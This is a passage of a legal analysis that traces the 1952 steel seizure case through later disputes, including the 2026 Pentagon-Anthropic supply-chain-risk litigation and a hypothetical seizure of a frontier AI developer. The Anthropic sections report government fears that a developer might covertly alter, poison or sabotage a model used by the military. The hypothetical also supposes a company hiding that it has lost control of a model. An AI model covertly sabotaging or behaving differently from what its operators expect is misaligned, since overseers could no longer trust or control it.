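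The price increase weakens Vinson's claim that seizure was the only course open to Truman. Vinson had considered two alternatives, a shutdown and a price concession that would ruin the stabilization programme. In July the government made a moderate concession, between the limit it had defended in April and the companies' demand. Truman could have made the same offer in April, though it might not have produced a settlement while the companies wanted more and the union insisted on a full union shop.

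### How much harm the strike did

The steel dispute accounted for about two-fifths of the 59.1 million working days lost to strikes nationwide in 1952, or roughly 24 million days. Herlihy and colleagues did not count workers in other industries who lost work because of the steel shortage. Plating's *Everybody's Business* (1952), an editorial in a metal-finishing journal, put the lost production at "several millions of tons". This is probably conservative, since Time's *Where's the Shortage?* reported that brief spring stoppages had already reduced output by 2.5 million tons.

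The defence programme suffered more as the strike went on. By July several makers of munitions and military trucks were warning they would soon have to cut production. The Army's largest shell-producing plant closed for lack of steel, and Secretary of Defense Lovett said the programme was "grinding to a halt". Officials tried to reopen selected mills to make special alloys for the most urgent weapons. Truman was reportedly considering a partial seizure under the Selective Service Act, the statute Justice Clark had said he should have used.

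These effects were serious but fell short of the immediate danger to soldiers that Truman had described. In his broadcast of 8 April, according to the Truman Library's text, he said he had to supply the troops with the weapons and ammunition "they need for their survival". On 10 June, more than a week into the strike, he told Congress that the country should be able to meet its most critical military needs because the companies and the union had promised to cooperate in making steel for the forces in combat. Time reported that steel was so plentiful in the spring that middlemen were cutting some of their prices. Truman also declined for more than seven weeks to seek the injunction that the law allowed him.

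The fighting in Korea also somewhat supports the view that he had overstated the danger. By December 1952, according to the U.S. Army's history of the war, United Nations artillery was firing nineteen rounds for every one it received. General Mark Clark, who commanded the United Nations forces, wrote in March 1953 that, as far as he could determine, no unit had been refused ammunition for an essential mission.

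The other reading is that existing stocks and good luck kept the damage down. General Clark also reported that ammunition shortages had limited what his forces could do. In November he had to cut the daily allowance for one type of heavy howitzer from 15 rounds to 9.4. He wrote that a sustained Communist offensive would have left his reserves dangerously low, but the Communist armies did not attack on that scale. Plentiful ordinary steel also did not help a factory that needed a particular alloy, and shell production lost at a closed plant in July might not cause shortages at the front until months later.

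It is difficult to say how much the strike contributed to the ammunition shortage. Lovett told General Clark in November that the problem had lasted for two years, and he listed a lack of brass cartridge cases among the bottlenecks. Time reported that an Army ordnance officer told senators the ammunition industry had almost completely shut down after the Second World War. In 1953 the majority of a Senate subcommittee concluded that the shortage had caused "needless loss of American lives" and, according to Time, blamed the Truman administration for misjudging Communist intentions. Poor planning was therefore probably a larger cause than the strike, although losing weeks of shell production must have made the shortage worse.

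The evidence suggests that the danger was real but slow to develop. Vinson was right that the strike would be long and would damage the rearmament programme. He had less reason to treat the damage as immediate, yet his theory depended on urgency, because he justified the seizure as a way to preserve the programme until Congress could act. Truman could not have known on 8 April how the summer would turn out, and the affidavits gave him good reason to fear the worst. But Congress was in session that night, and in June the Senate took less than a day to vote on his request for a seizure law.

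## How the government has argued for power over companies since 1952

Baldridge told Judge Pine that the government was not relying on any statute. Government lawyers were careful not to repeat that position in three later disputes over a president's power to interfere with private companies, one in 1981 and two in 2026. They began with an act of Congress, used the President's constitutional role to support a broad reading of it, and asked judges to accept the executive's account of the facts.

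The steel decision gave later administrations good reason to base their claims of power over companies on statutes, since under Justice Jackson's scheme a president is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval. They also had more statutes to choose from. In 1977 Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat control many dealings in foreign-owned property.

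### Iranian assets and American creditors

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. President Carter declared an emergency under the 1977 Act and froze the Iranian government's assets in the United States (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013, *Dames & Moore v. Regan*). The Treasury then issued regulations that made any court order or lien against those assets void unless the government had authorised it.

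Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, sued Iran for about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power plant. It obtained attachments, court orders that hold a defendant's property to pay a possible judgment. In January 1981 the United States secured the hostages' release by agreeing to end lawsuits like this one and send the claims to an international tribunal. Carter cancelled the attachments, and President Reagan suspended the claims in American courts. The firm sued Treasury Secretary Donald Regan, arguing that both presidents had exceeded their powers.

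To justify cancelling the attachments, the government could cite a specific statute, the 1977 Act, which lets a president "nullify" or "void" the exercise of rights in property in which a foreign country has an interest. Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk during the steel case, wrote the Supreme Court's opinion upholding the cancellation. According to Justia's summary, he quoted Jackson's statement that when Congress has authorised an action, the burden of persuasion "would rest heavily upon any who might attack it".

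Suspending the claims was harder to justify. The government cited the 1977 Act and the Hostage Act of 1868, but the Court found that neither gave the President this power. It upheld the suspension anyway, because the two acts showed that Congress was willing to give presidents wide discretion in such crises, and because Congress had long accepted that presidents could settle Americans' claims against foreign governments. Congress had set up a procedure in 1949 for distributing money from such settlements, and presidents had made at least ten of them since 1952.

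Perlman had also relied on related statutes, past practice and the silence of Congress, but his evidence was much weaker than the government's in the 1981 claims settlement case. Congress had passed laws to help carry out such settlements, but it had refused to include a seizure power in the Taft-Hartley Act. Frankfurter had found too few earlier seizures to amount to a settled practice. The Court applied his test again in 1981, and the government met it.

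The government had also prepared its position by having regulations in force before Dames & Moore obtained its attachments, so those attachments were always subject to the government's permission. Truman's administration had made no such preparation, despite months of warning. The justices in 1981 also found no jurisdictional obstacle to the firm suing for compensation in the Court of Claims if it thought the suspension of its claim was a taking. In 1952, doubt about that remedy had helped the steel companies get their injunction.

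*Dames & Moore* is still a weak precedent for taking over a business. The firm could no longer pursue its claim in American courts, but it could take the claim to the tribunal, and the government did not seize its offices or run its affairs. The settlement was also part of an agreement with a foreign government. The Court stressed that it was attempting "to lay down no general guidelines covering other situations not involved here".

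### Tariffs under the emergency powers statute

The dispute over President Trump's tariffs was about the meaning of the same sentence in the 1977 Act. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from almost every trading partner. Several businesses sued, including Learning Resources, a maker of educational toys. The Act lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, but it does not mention tariffs.

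The government argued that a tariff is an ordinary way to regulate imports. Its main precedent was President Nixon's temporary import surcharge of 1971, which an appeals court had upheld under an older law with similar wording. The government used the Constitution to support this argument. According to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*, it presented the case as one about presidential power in foreign affairs and national emergencies, which gave judges a reason to read the statute broadly.

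In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the government had conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. The government relied only on the Act, whereas Baldridge had taken the opposite position on the source of the power. Its position on judicial review was close to his, however, because it maintained that courts could not review the declaration of an emergency. Roberts pointed out that Congress could then stop the tariffs only with enough votes to override a veto. Truman's promise to obey any law Congress passed had the same weakness, since he could veto the law.

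The Court ruled against the tariffs on 20 February 2026 by six votes to three. The majority distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains. Justices Thomas and Alito joined Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*. Kavanaugh thought that tariffs were a traditional means of regulating imports and that the Act's wording covered them.

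Because the government claimed no power outside the Act, the justices did not need the steel case to decide the dispute. Roberts instead used it to explain why courts should hesitate to read emergency statutes broadly. In a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined, he repeated Jackson's warning that emergency powers tend to "kindle emergencies". Jackson was arguing against a power claimed without a statute, so Roberts extended the warning to powers that a president says Congress has granted.

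The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* ranks the ruling against Trump's IEEPA tariffs alongside the steel case as one of the most significant judicial rejections of executive power. The ruling may be that important, but its legal effect was narrower, because it settled what one statute allows and left the President free to try others. On the day he lost, Trump announced a new tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15 per cent for 150 days. After his defeat, Truman had to ask Congress for a new seizure law and did not get one.

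### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The second dispute of 2026 involved Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses".

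The best account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if they refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, the Department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it.

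Anthropic refused, and Hegseth carried out only the first threat. The government therefore never issued an order under the Defense Production Act that a court could review in this dispute.

Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions on social media on 27 February, before the Department had completed the paperwork. Their lawyers later defended much less than the two men had announced:

| Subject | What officials said in public | What government lawyers argued in court |
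|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Trump ordered "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology | The President may supervise the executive branch under Article II |
| Military contractors | Hegseth barred them from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" | No statute authorised a ban this broad, and the post had no legal force |
| The risk | Anthropic had shown "arrogance" and wanted "veto power" over military operations | Anthropic might supply a version of Claude that it had secretly altered |

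The government did claim one modest power without a statute. In a March filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, its lawyers said that Trump's order came from his constitutional power over the executive branch, "while the Secretary acted pursuant to statute". Truman had claimed control over the steel companies' property, whereas a president who tells his own agencies to stop buying a product is not claiming control over the company that makes it.

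Trump came closer to Truman's position when he warned Anthropic that if it did not help during a six-month phase-out, he would "use the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply". He did not name a law. Nothing came of the threat in court, perhaps because Anthropic had already offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

The other broad claim was Hegseth's ban on contractors, which would have forced private companies to choose between the military and Anthropic, even for business unrelated to defence. His lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it and did not claim authority under the Constitution. They suggested that he could not have meant what he wrote, because he lacked the power to order it. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also said his and Trump's posts had no legal standing and so were causing no irreparable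 harm. Baldridge, by contrast, had defended all of Truman's claim and more.

### The California judgment

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two statutes, and the company challenged them in different courts. It sued in California over section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington over the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

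Lin suspended the government's actions with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

Lin also held that Hegseth had not met the conditions of section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She thought this meant covert acts, not an open disagreement over contract terms. Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which ones he had considered. He asserted that none were reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any.

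These findings show the disadvantage of relying on a statute, which is that the judge can check whether the government met its conditions. Baldridge had given Pine no statutory conditions to check.

The steel case is also harder to use against a president who relies on a statute, as Anthropic found when it cited the case against Trump's order. It argued that he had neither statutory nor constitutional authority to ban its products from every agency. Lin rejected this claim, although she found the order unlawful on other grounds. She cited *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about the closure of a naval shipyard, in which the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. The Court had distinguished the steel case because Truman's lawyers conceded that he had no statutory authority. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes only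 in passing, and Lin thought this was not enough to show that Trump had clearly exceeded whatever constitutional authority he had over federal purchasing.

The steel case helped Anthropic more on remedies. The government objected that a court cannot issue a declaratory judgment against the President. Citing the steel decision, Lin answered that Trump was not a party and that her order would bind only the agencies carrying out his instructions. Pine had given much the same answer to the argument that Sawyer was Truman's "alter ego".

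### Deference and the appeals court

The government also asked both courts to defer to its judgment about national security. Deference mattered more than it had in 1952, because Anthropic, unlike the steel companies, disputed the central facts.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, had written a four-page memorandum to justify the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it, and that the Department tested each new model first. The government did not contest this, but its lawyers argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

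Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found no articulable reason to suspect sabotage. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say "I think we are very close here" on a new contract. She also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because the threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security. This point is weaker than the email, because a government can need a product and still distrust the company that makes it.

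The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. The same court reasoned similarly when it suspended Pine's injunctions in 1952.

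In its merits brief in May, the government argued that Hegseth had acted well within his statutory discretion (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). The court agreed, two to one, on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic's conduct met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

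The two courts applied different statutes, so their rulings do not directly conflict. They also disagreed about how much evidence the government needs when it predicts what a company might do. Katsas accepted a reasonable fear, while Lin wanted some sign that Anthropic would interfere with its models. If the government relies on a statute and persuades a court to take Katsas's approach, it can win without proving much about the danger.

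Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

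At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had won in one court and lost in the other. The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work under the 2018 Act. Lin ruled against the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

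## The 1952 arguments applied to the seizure of a frontier AI developer

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic and cut it off from defence work, but it never tried to run the company. Suppose a later president does try to run an AI developer, one that has trained a model officials believe can break into power grids and military networks. The company plans to release the model and refuses to supply it to the armed forces on their terms, and the intelligence agencies think foreign spies are close to stealing it.

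In a hypothetical seizure, the president declares an emergency late one evening and orders the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of an AI company's data centres and model weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) and to direct its staff. As in 1952, the company's chief executive becomes "Operating Manager for the United States" and the shareholders keep title. The order refers to the Constitution and laws in general but names no statute. The company sues the Secretary the next morning.

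No court has ruled on the seizure of a frontier AI developer, so any prediction is an inference from the steel case and later decisions. Truman wanted the mills to keep making steel, whereas this president wants to obtain the model for the armed forces and keep it from almost everyone else. A statute that helps a president keep production going may be useless for obtaining a model and restricting access to it.

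### Judge Pine's questions

When Pine asked where the power to seize the mills came from, Baldridge disclaimed any statutory authority. The same answer would hurt the government's case more today, because it would give up the benefit of *Dalton v. Specter*, which Judge Lin cited in rejecting one of Anthropic's claims, and bring the seizure back under *Youngstown*. The government could also no longer claim Jackson's first category, in which a president acts with the approval of Congress.

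Accepting the word "unlimited" would do at least as much damage, because a judge would want to know whose property the government could seize next. Many AI developers rent their computers from cloud companies that serve thousands of other customers. If the emergency justifies taking this developer's data centres, the government's lawyer has to say whether it also justifies taking the cloud company's, or a university's. An order drafted in a hurry could easily repeat Sawyer's mistake of seizing Lavino, a small firm that had never bargained alongside the steel companies.

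Baldridge also said that no court could decide whether the emergency was real. This did little harm to his case on the facts, because the steel companies agreed that the country needed steel. An AI developer would probably dispute the danger, and it would have engineers and test results to support its position. The government would do better to show the judge its evidence and ask for deference, since a judge who can't see the evidence has no basis for deferring. That approach was enough to persuade the Washington appeals court in September 2026.

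Pine's hypothetical cases would need only small changes to fit an AI developer. He asked whether a court could intervene if the President had Baldridge arrested and executed. Today he might ask whether the Secretary could stop an engineer from resigning. The government's lawyer would have to say no, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and that makes the order's third part, the direction of staff, much less useful. Steelworkers could run the same furnaces under government control, but an AI developer depends more on what its researchers know and have never written down. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, treats this unwritten knowledge as one of the main issues in any takeover.

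Pine's other hypothetical was the seizure of Baldridge's house. Baldridge declined to answer "a case in that extremity". Because a model's weights are files, the modern equivalent is agents seizing a researcher's home computer that might hold a copy. A prepared government lawyer could answer that a court could stop them, since the seizure order covers only the facilities it lists and the Fourth Amendment protects the rest.

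The government should drop the argument that the Secretary is only the President's "alter ego". It failed before Judge Pine and in the Supreme Court, and Judge Lin readily rejected a similar objection in 2026.

### Combined powers and the duty to execute defence laws

A more careful lawyer would combine the president's powers, as Perlman did. Each power has some connection to the imagined seizure: the armed forces want the model, foreign governments want to steal it, and Congress has paid for defence programmes that use AI. But Perlman had similar connections and still lacked a power that reached private property at home. The threat from foreign spies does not supply one.

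Justice Burton left open what a president may do about an invasion or attack, and in *United States v. Russell* the Court accepted that an officer may take property when the danger leaves no time for anything else. Together, these would support a brief interruption much better than a takeover. If the model were attacking a power grid, an official who cut off the electricity to the data centre could reasonably claim to be repelling an attack. The same official would have a far weaker claim to choose the company's next training run a month later. Neither Burton nor the *Russell* Court was considering anything like an AI model, so a judge might not extend their reasoning even to cutting off the electricity.

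One reason to divide an order seizing an AI developer into parts is that the emergency may justify shutting down a model and guarding its weights without justifying running the company. Truman's lawyers had to defend Sawyer's power over wages along with his possession of the mills, and the companies' most urgent complaint was about the power over wages.

Vinson's argument works only if the seizure would preserve a programme that Congress has enacted. He added up military appropriations to show how much Congress had committed to rearmament. A modern lawyer could try to do the same with appropriations under the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts these at $13.1 billion or more since fiscal year 2020. But $10 billion of that was for the COVID-19 pandemic, and spending on vaccines and minerals doesn't show that Congress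 has committed to one company's AI model. The lawyer would need to find laws about military AI and show that the armed forces could not carry them out with another developer's model.

The argument is weaker still for the president's other aim, keeping the model from the public. At the start of December 2026 none of the main federal bills on frontier AI safety had become law, so a president could not claim to be executing a federal ban on dangerous releases. If Congress passed such a ban, the president could rely on it but would have to use the methods it provides, as the steel companies argued from *Little v. Barreme*.

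### Whether money could repair the loss

The government's lawyers would again offer compensation as a reason to refuse an injunction, and they have better authority for this than Perlman had. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker tried to stop a federal agency from using and disclosing data it had submitted. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that a company that can sue for payment cannot block the taking. But the Court limited this rule to a taking "duly authorized by law". The Secretary of Commerce would be acting without a statute, unlike the agency in *Monsanto*. The argument would therefore be circular, as it was in 1952, because the lawyers would be offering compensation to avoid a ruling on whether anyone had authorised the seizure.

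The company would also have a stronger claim of irreparable injury than the steelmakers did. The government returned in June the same mills it had taken in April, but if the Secretary's staff copied the model's weights, each copy would work as well as the original. A court could order the government to return the data centres and delete every copy, but the company could not reliably check whether a contractor or another agency had kept one.

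Trade secrets are even harder to give back. A court order cannot undo what officials have learned about the company's training methods, and those methods lose much of their value once competitors learn them. In *Monsanto*, the Court said that the owner of a trade secret loses the property interest in the data once others receive it.

The loss would also be hard to calculate. Stephens of U.S. Steel could estimate the cost of a wage increase to the nearest $100,000, which helped the government argue that a court could simply award the money. An AI developer's finances are much less settled. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, about 47 times its level in early 2025, but still called its profitability fragile. A court would have to guess what such a company might have earned if it had kept a lead of several months over its rivals. Black's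 second reason for upholding the injunction was, in substance, that some losses are "difficult or impossible" to measure, and that reason would apply with more force here.

The government's best reply is that the public danger is irreversible too. If the judge returns the company to its owners and the company then publishes the weights, or spies copy them, no later ruling can undo that. The harm from a steel strike, by contrast, grew slowly and ended when the men went back to work. The Washington appeals court made a similar comparison in April 2026, when it refused to suspend Anthropic's designation.

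The reply still depends on evidence about what the company would do. Proof that the model can attack a power grid does not show that the company would release it before the trial. If the company promised the judge that it would withhold the model until then, much of the danger would disappear, although the model could still be stolen.

A court could address both sides' fears as the Supreme Court did on 3 May 1952, when it left Sawyer in possession of the mills but froze wages. The court could let the Secretary guard the data centres while forbidding anyone to copy the weights, disclose the company's methods or use the model elsewhere. The government could hardly oppose this if it had justified the seizure by the danger of theft, since every new copy gives a thief another target. If it objected that the armed forces needed the model at once, it would have to prove that need separately. The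 government's lawyers could remove most of the company's irreparable injury by offering these terms at the first hearing. Baldridge refused a chance to make a comparable concession on wages.

### What the Defense Production Act still allows

*Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that President Trump thought the Defense Production Act and other existing laws already gave the government power to rein in AI threats. Experts warned that such laws had never been tested on frontier models.

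As a basis for seizing a company, the Act is weaker now than it was in 1952. Truman could have used its second title to requisition supplies or to go to court for a plant. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the Act's powers over prices, wages and labour disputes. Three of the original seven titles survive, and the Congressional Research Service describes them as follows:

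- **Title I** lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, where this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".
- **Title III** provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things that defence needs.
- **Title VII** contains definitions and several general powers, such as arranging voluntary agreements with industry.

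Under Title I, the president could achieve part of the imagined order's purpose by requiring the company to accept a defence contract for the use of its model and to serve the armed forces before its other customers. To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply.

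It is uncertain how far Title I reaches beyond that. An analysis in Lawfare, written during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, argues that it depends on what the government demands, because Congress designed the Act's core powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories. On that reasoning, a demand for priority access to a service the company already sells is the easiest to defend. An order to train a different model would be harder to defend, and an order to hand over the weights harder still.

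President Biden set a limited precedent for applying the Act to AI when he used Title VII to make developers report on their training, safety tests and weights. That order has since been rescinded. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, points out that the precedent makes it difficult for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. It also calls the move from Title VII to Title I "an enormous escalation".

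A compulsory contract would still leave the company in charge of its own data centres. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which Justice Clark thought Truman should have used, remains in force and allows seizure after a producer fails to fill an order. But it covers goods for the armed forces, and it is doubtful whether model weights, or access to a model over the internet, count as goods. The government would also first have to place an order and give the company a chance to fill it. Section 18 is also a poor fit for a president who wants to stop a model's release.

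Title I was in force on 5 December 2026 but was due to expire six days later unless Congress extended it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) had moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December as part of a stopgap spending measure. The measure passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress had not agreed on a replacement by 25 November, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Act had lapsed at least twice in the previous 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that do not expire, but the power to compel contracts is not one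 of them.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the law to September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could use the title only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The imagined president declares an emergency anyway, so the new condition would be easy to meet. The bill would matter more as evidence that Congress wants to limit this power.

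### The pending AI bills and the lesson of 1947

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth bill, from July, would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or stop their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

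| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised bill | Independent organisations test models; the government may block dangerous ones; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Announced 3 December | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; limits on the growth of capabilities; emergency orders to halt a model |
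| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Introduced in July | Homeland Security may order a shutdown |

None of these powers would let the government take possession of a company. If Congress enacted one of the bills, a developer's lawyers could interpret the lack of a seizure power as a prohibition on seizure, as Frankfurter did with the Taft-Hartley Act.

The SAFE AI Act would give the company the closest parallel. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce could halt a dangerous model, and in the imagined case the same official has seized the developer. The company would argue that Congress had foreseen this danger and chosen a smaller remedy. Its lawyers would also quote the sponsors. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the emergency authority "targeted" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a summary of the July version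 of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes the new regulator's rulemaking power as "narrow".

The government could answer that a halting order works only if the company obeys it, and that Congress had not considered what to do if the company refused. This argument would be fair if the company had defied an order, but much weaker if the Secretary had never issued one, just as Perlman struggled to explain why Truman had not tried an injunction. The government might also point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. But Hashim and colleagues expect the emergency power to start almost immediately, so the delay would leave a smaller gap than it seems to.

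The government's case would be weaker if the House had voted down a seizure clause, as it did in 1947, than if Congress had simply left one out. If a member of Congress proposed letting the Secretary take possession of a developer that ignores a halting order, and the House rejected the proposal, a later president who seized a developer without a statute would probably fall into Jackson's third category, where presidential power is weakest. The government could argue that members voted no for many different reasons, as they do in most votes, but that argument did not persuade the Court in 1952.

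Bills that never reach a vote are much weaker evidence, because they show only what their sponsors wanted. As long as all four bills remain pending, the government can still argue that Congress has said nothing about seizing AI developers, and that the case belongs in Jackson's "zone of twilight". The company would point out that the requisition power expired in 1953. That helps its case somewhat, but Congress let the power lapse as the Korean War ended, which is weaker evidence than a refusal to grant one after a debate about AI would be.

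Congress could prevent much of this argument by addressing seizure in the bill. It could authorise a short seizure under strict conditions or forbid one. A clause saying that the act neither grants nor removes any power to seize would leave the constitutional question open, but would make it harder for either side to argue that Congress had implicitly approved or rejected seizure.

### How far published opinion supports a seizure

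Commentators have written more about whether a government would nationalise AI developers than about whether the law allows it. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology executives in June 2026 that they were too relaxed about the possibility. According to Fortune, he said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading developers. This political prediction gives a court no reason to uphold a seizure.

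A commenter on *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, suspects that if the government became sufficiently alarmed about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "the economic/legal challenges would be figured out". This could well be right if it means that a frightened Congress would pass a law, but it is less convincing as a forecast that judges would give way. In 1952 the justices had sworn statements that soldiers might run short of ammunition, and six of them still ruled against Truman.

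Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a strong system for tracking and licensing these models would "almost certainly require new legislation", though existing laws might achieve some of its aims. If a licensing system needs a new statute, the case for requiring one before the government takes over a developer seems stronger, although a single emergency seizure is different from a permanent system.

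The argument from necessity deserves more weight than the legal position alone suggests. A company might be unable to protect its weights from a foreign government, or might lose control of a model and hide the fact. If taking physical possession were the only way to prevent a disaster, few judges would want to order the Secretary to leave immediately. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* asks when a government would decide that a developer is too important to stay in private hands, and warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains.

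That warning is useful here, because the imagined order combines several aims that the government might achieve separately. A compulsory contract could supply the armed forces, if Title I is still in force. A halting order could prevent a release, if Congress authorises such orders. Taking possession would also give the government physical control of the weights and authority over the staff, and it would have to show why it needed them. According to Hashim and colleagues, the approval system in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to new models, so the administration's lawyers would also need to explain why that approach had not been enough.

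The government can sometimes do a great deal without naming a law when a company cooperates. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, found that the Pentagon had bought shares in important suppliers without ever stating its legal basis, and that its likely justifications did not hold up. A supplier that has taken the government's money has little reason to sue, but a developer that lost control of its weights overnight would have a strong reason, and a court could be reviewing the legal basis within hours.

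### Preparing for the first hearing

Truman's administration had about five months' warning of the steel strike and placed no orders under section 18. An administration worried about AI developers could start preparing much earlier. Its lawyers could draft a Title I order, decide whether section 18 can cover an AI model, and record what each statute would achieve and why it might fall short. The record has to contain real reasons, and Judge Lin could find none for Hegseth's decision to rule out milder measures against Anthropic.

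The evidence should cover the company as well as its technology. Lovett could swear to the army's need for steel, but he could not say whether the steelworkers would obey an injunction. For an AI developer, officials would need test results showing what the model can do, and separate evidence that the company intends to release it or cannot protect it. Clark asked Perlman how a court could get facts that the government would not reveal. A president who needs the court's trust should have an answer, so if some of the evidence is secret, the lawyers should arrange to show it to the judge in private.

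Going to Congress first is the hardest advice to follow, because a refusal would become evidence against the president. Truman's 1950 request for power to seize the coal mines caused him trouble two years later. Asking is still probably the better risk. A president who avoids Congress for fear of losing the vote has a weak claim to be preserving its programmes. Congress can also move quickly, as the Senate did in June 1952 when it voted on Truman's request in less than a day. If there is no time to ask first, the president can send Congress a bill on the night of the seizure and press for a vote. Truman sent a message the next morning but told Congress that it did not need to act at once.

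The order should also limit the seizure. It could expire after, say, 20 days unless Congress approved it, list the buildings it covers, forbid copying model weights, and allow a court to review the facts. Frankfurter left open whether a seizure of that kind would be lawful, and nobody knows whether the current justices would allow one. But a fixed expiry date would answer the objection that Congress could end the seizure only by overriding a veto.

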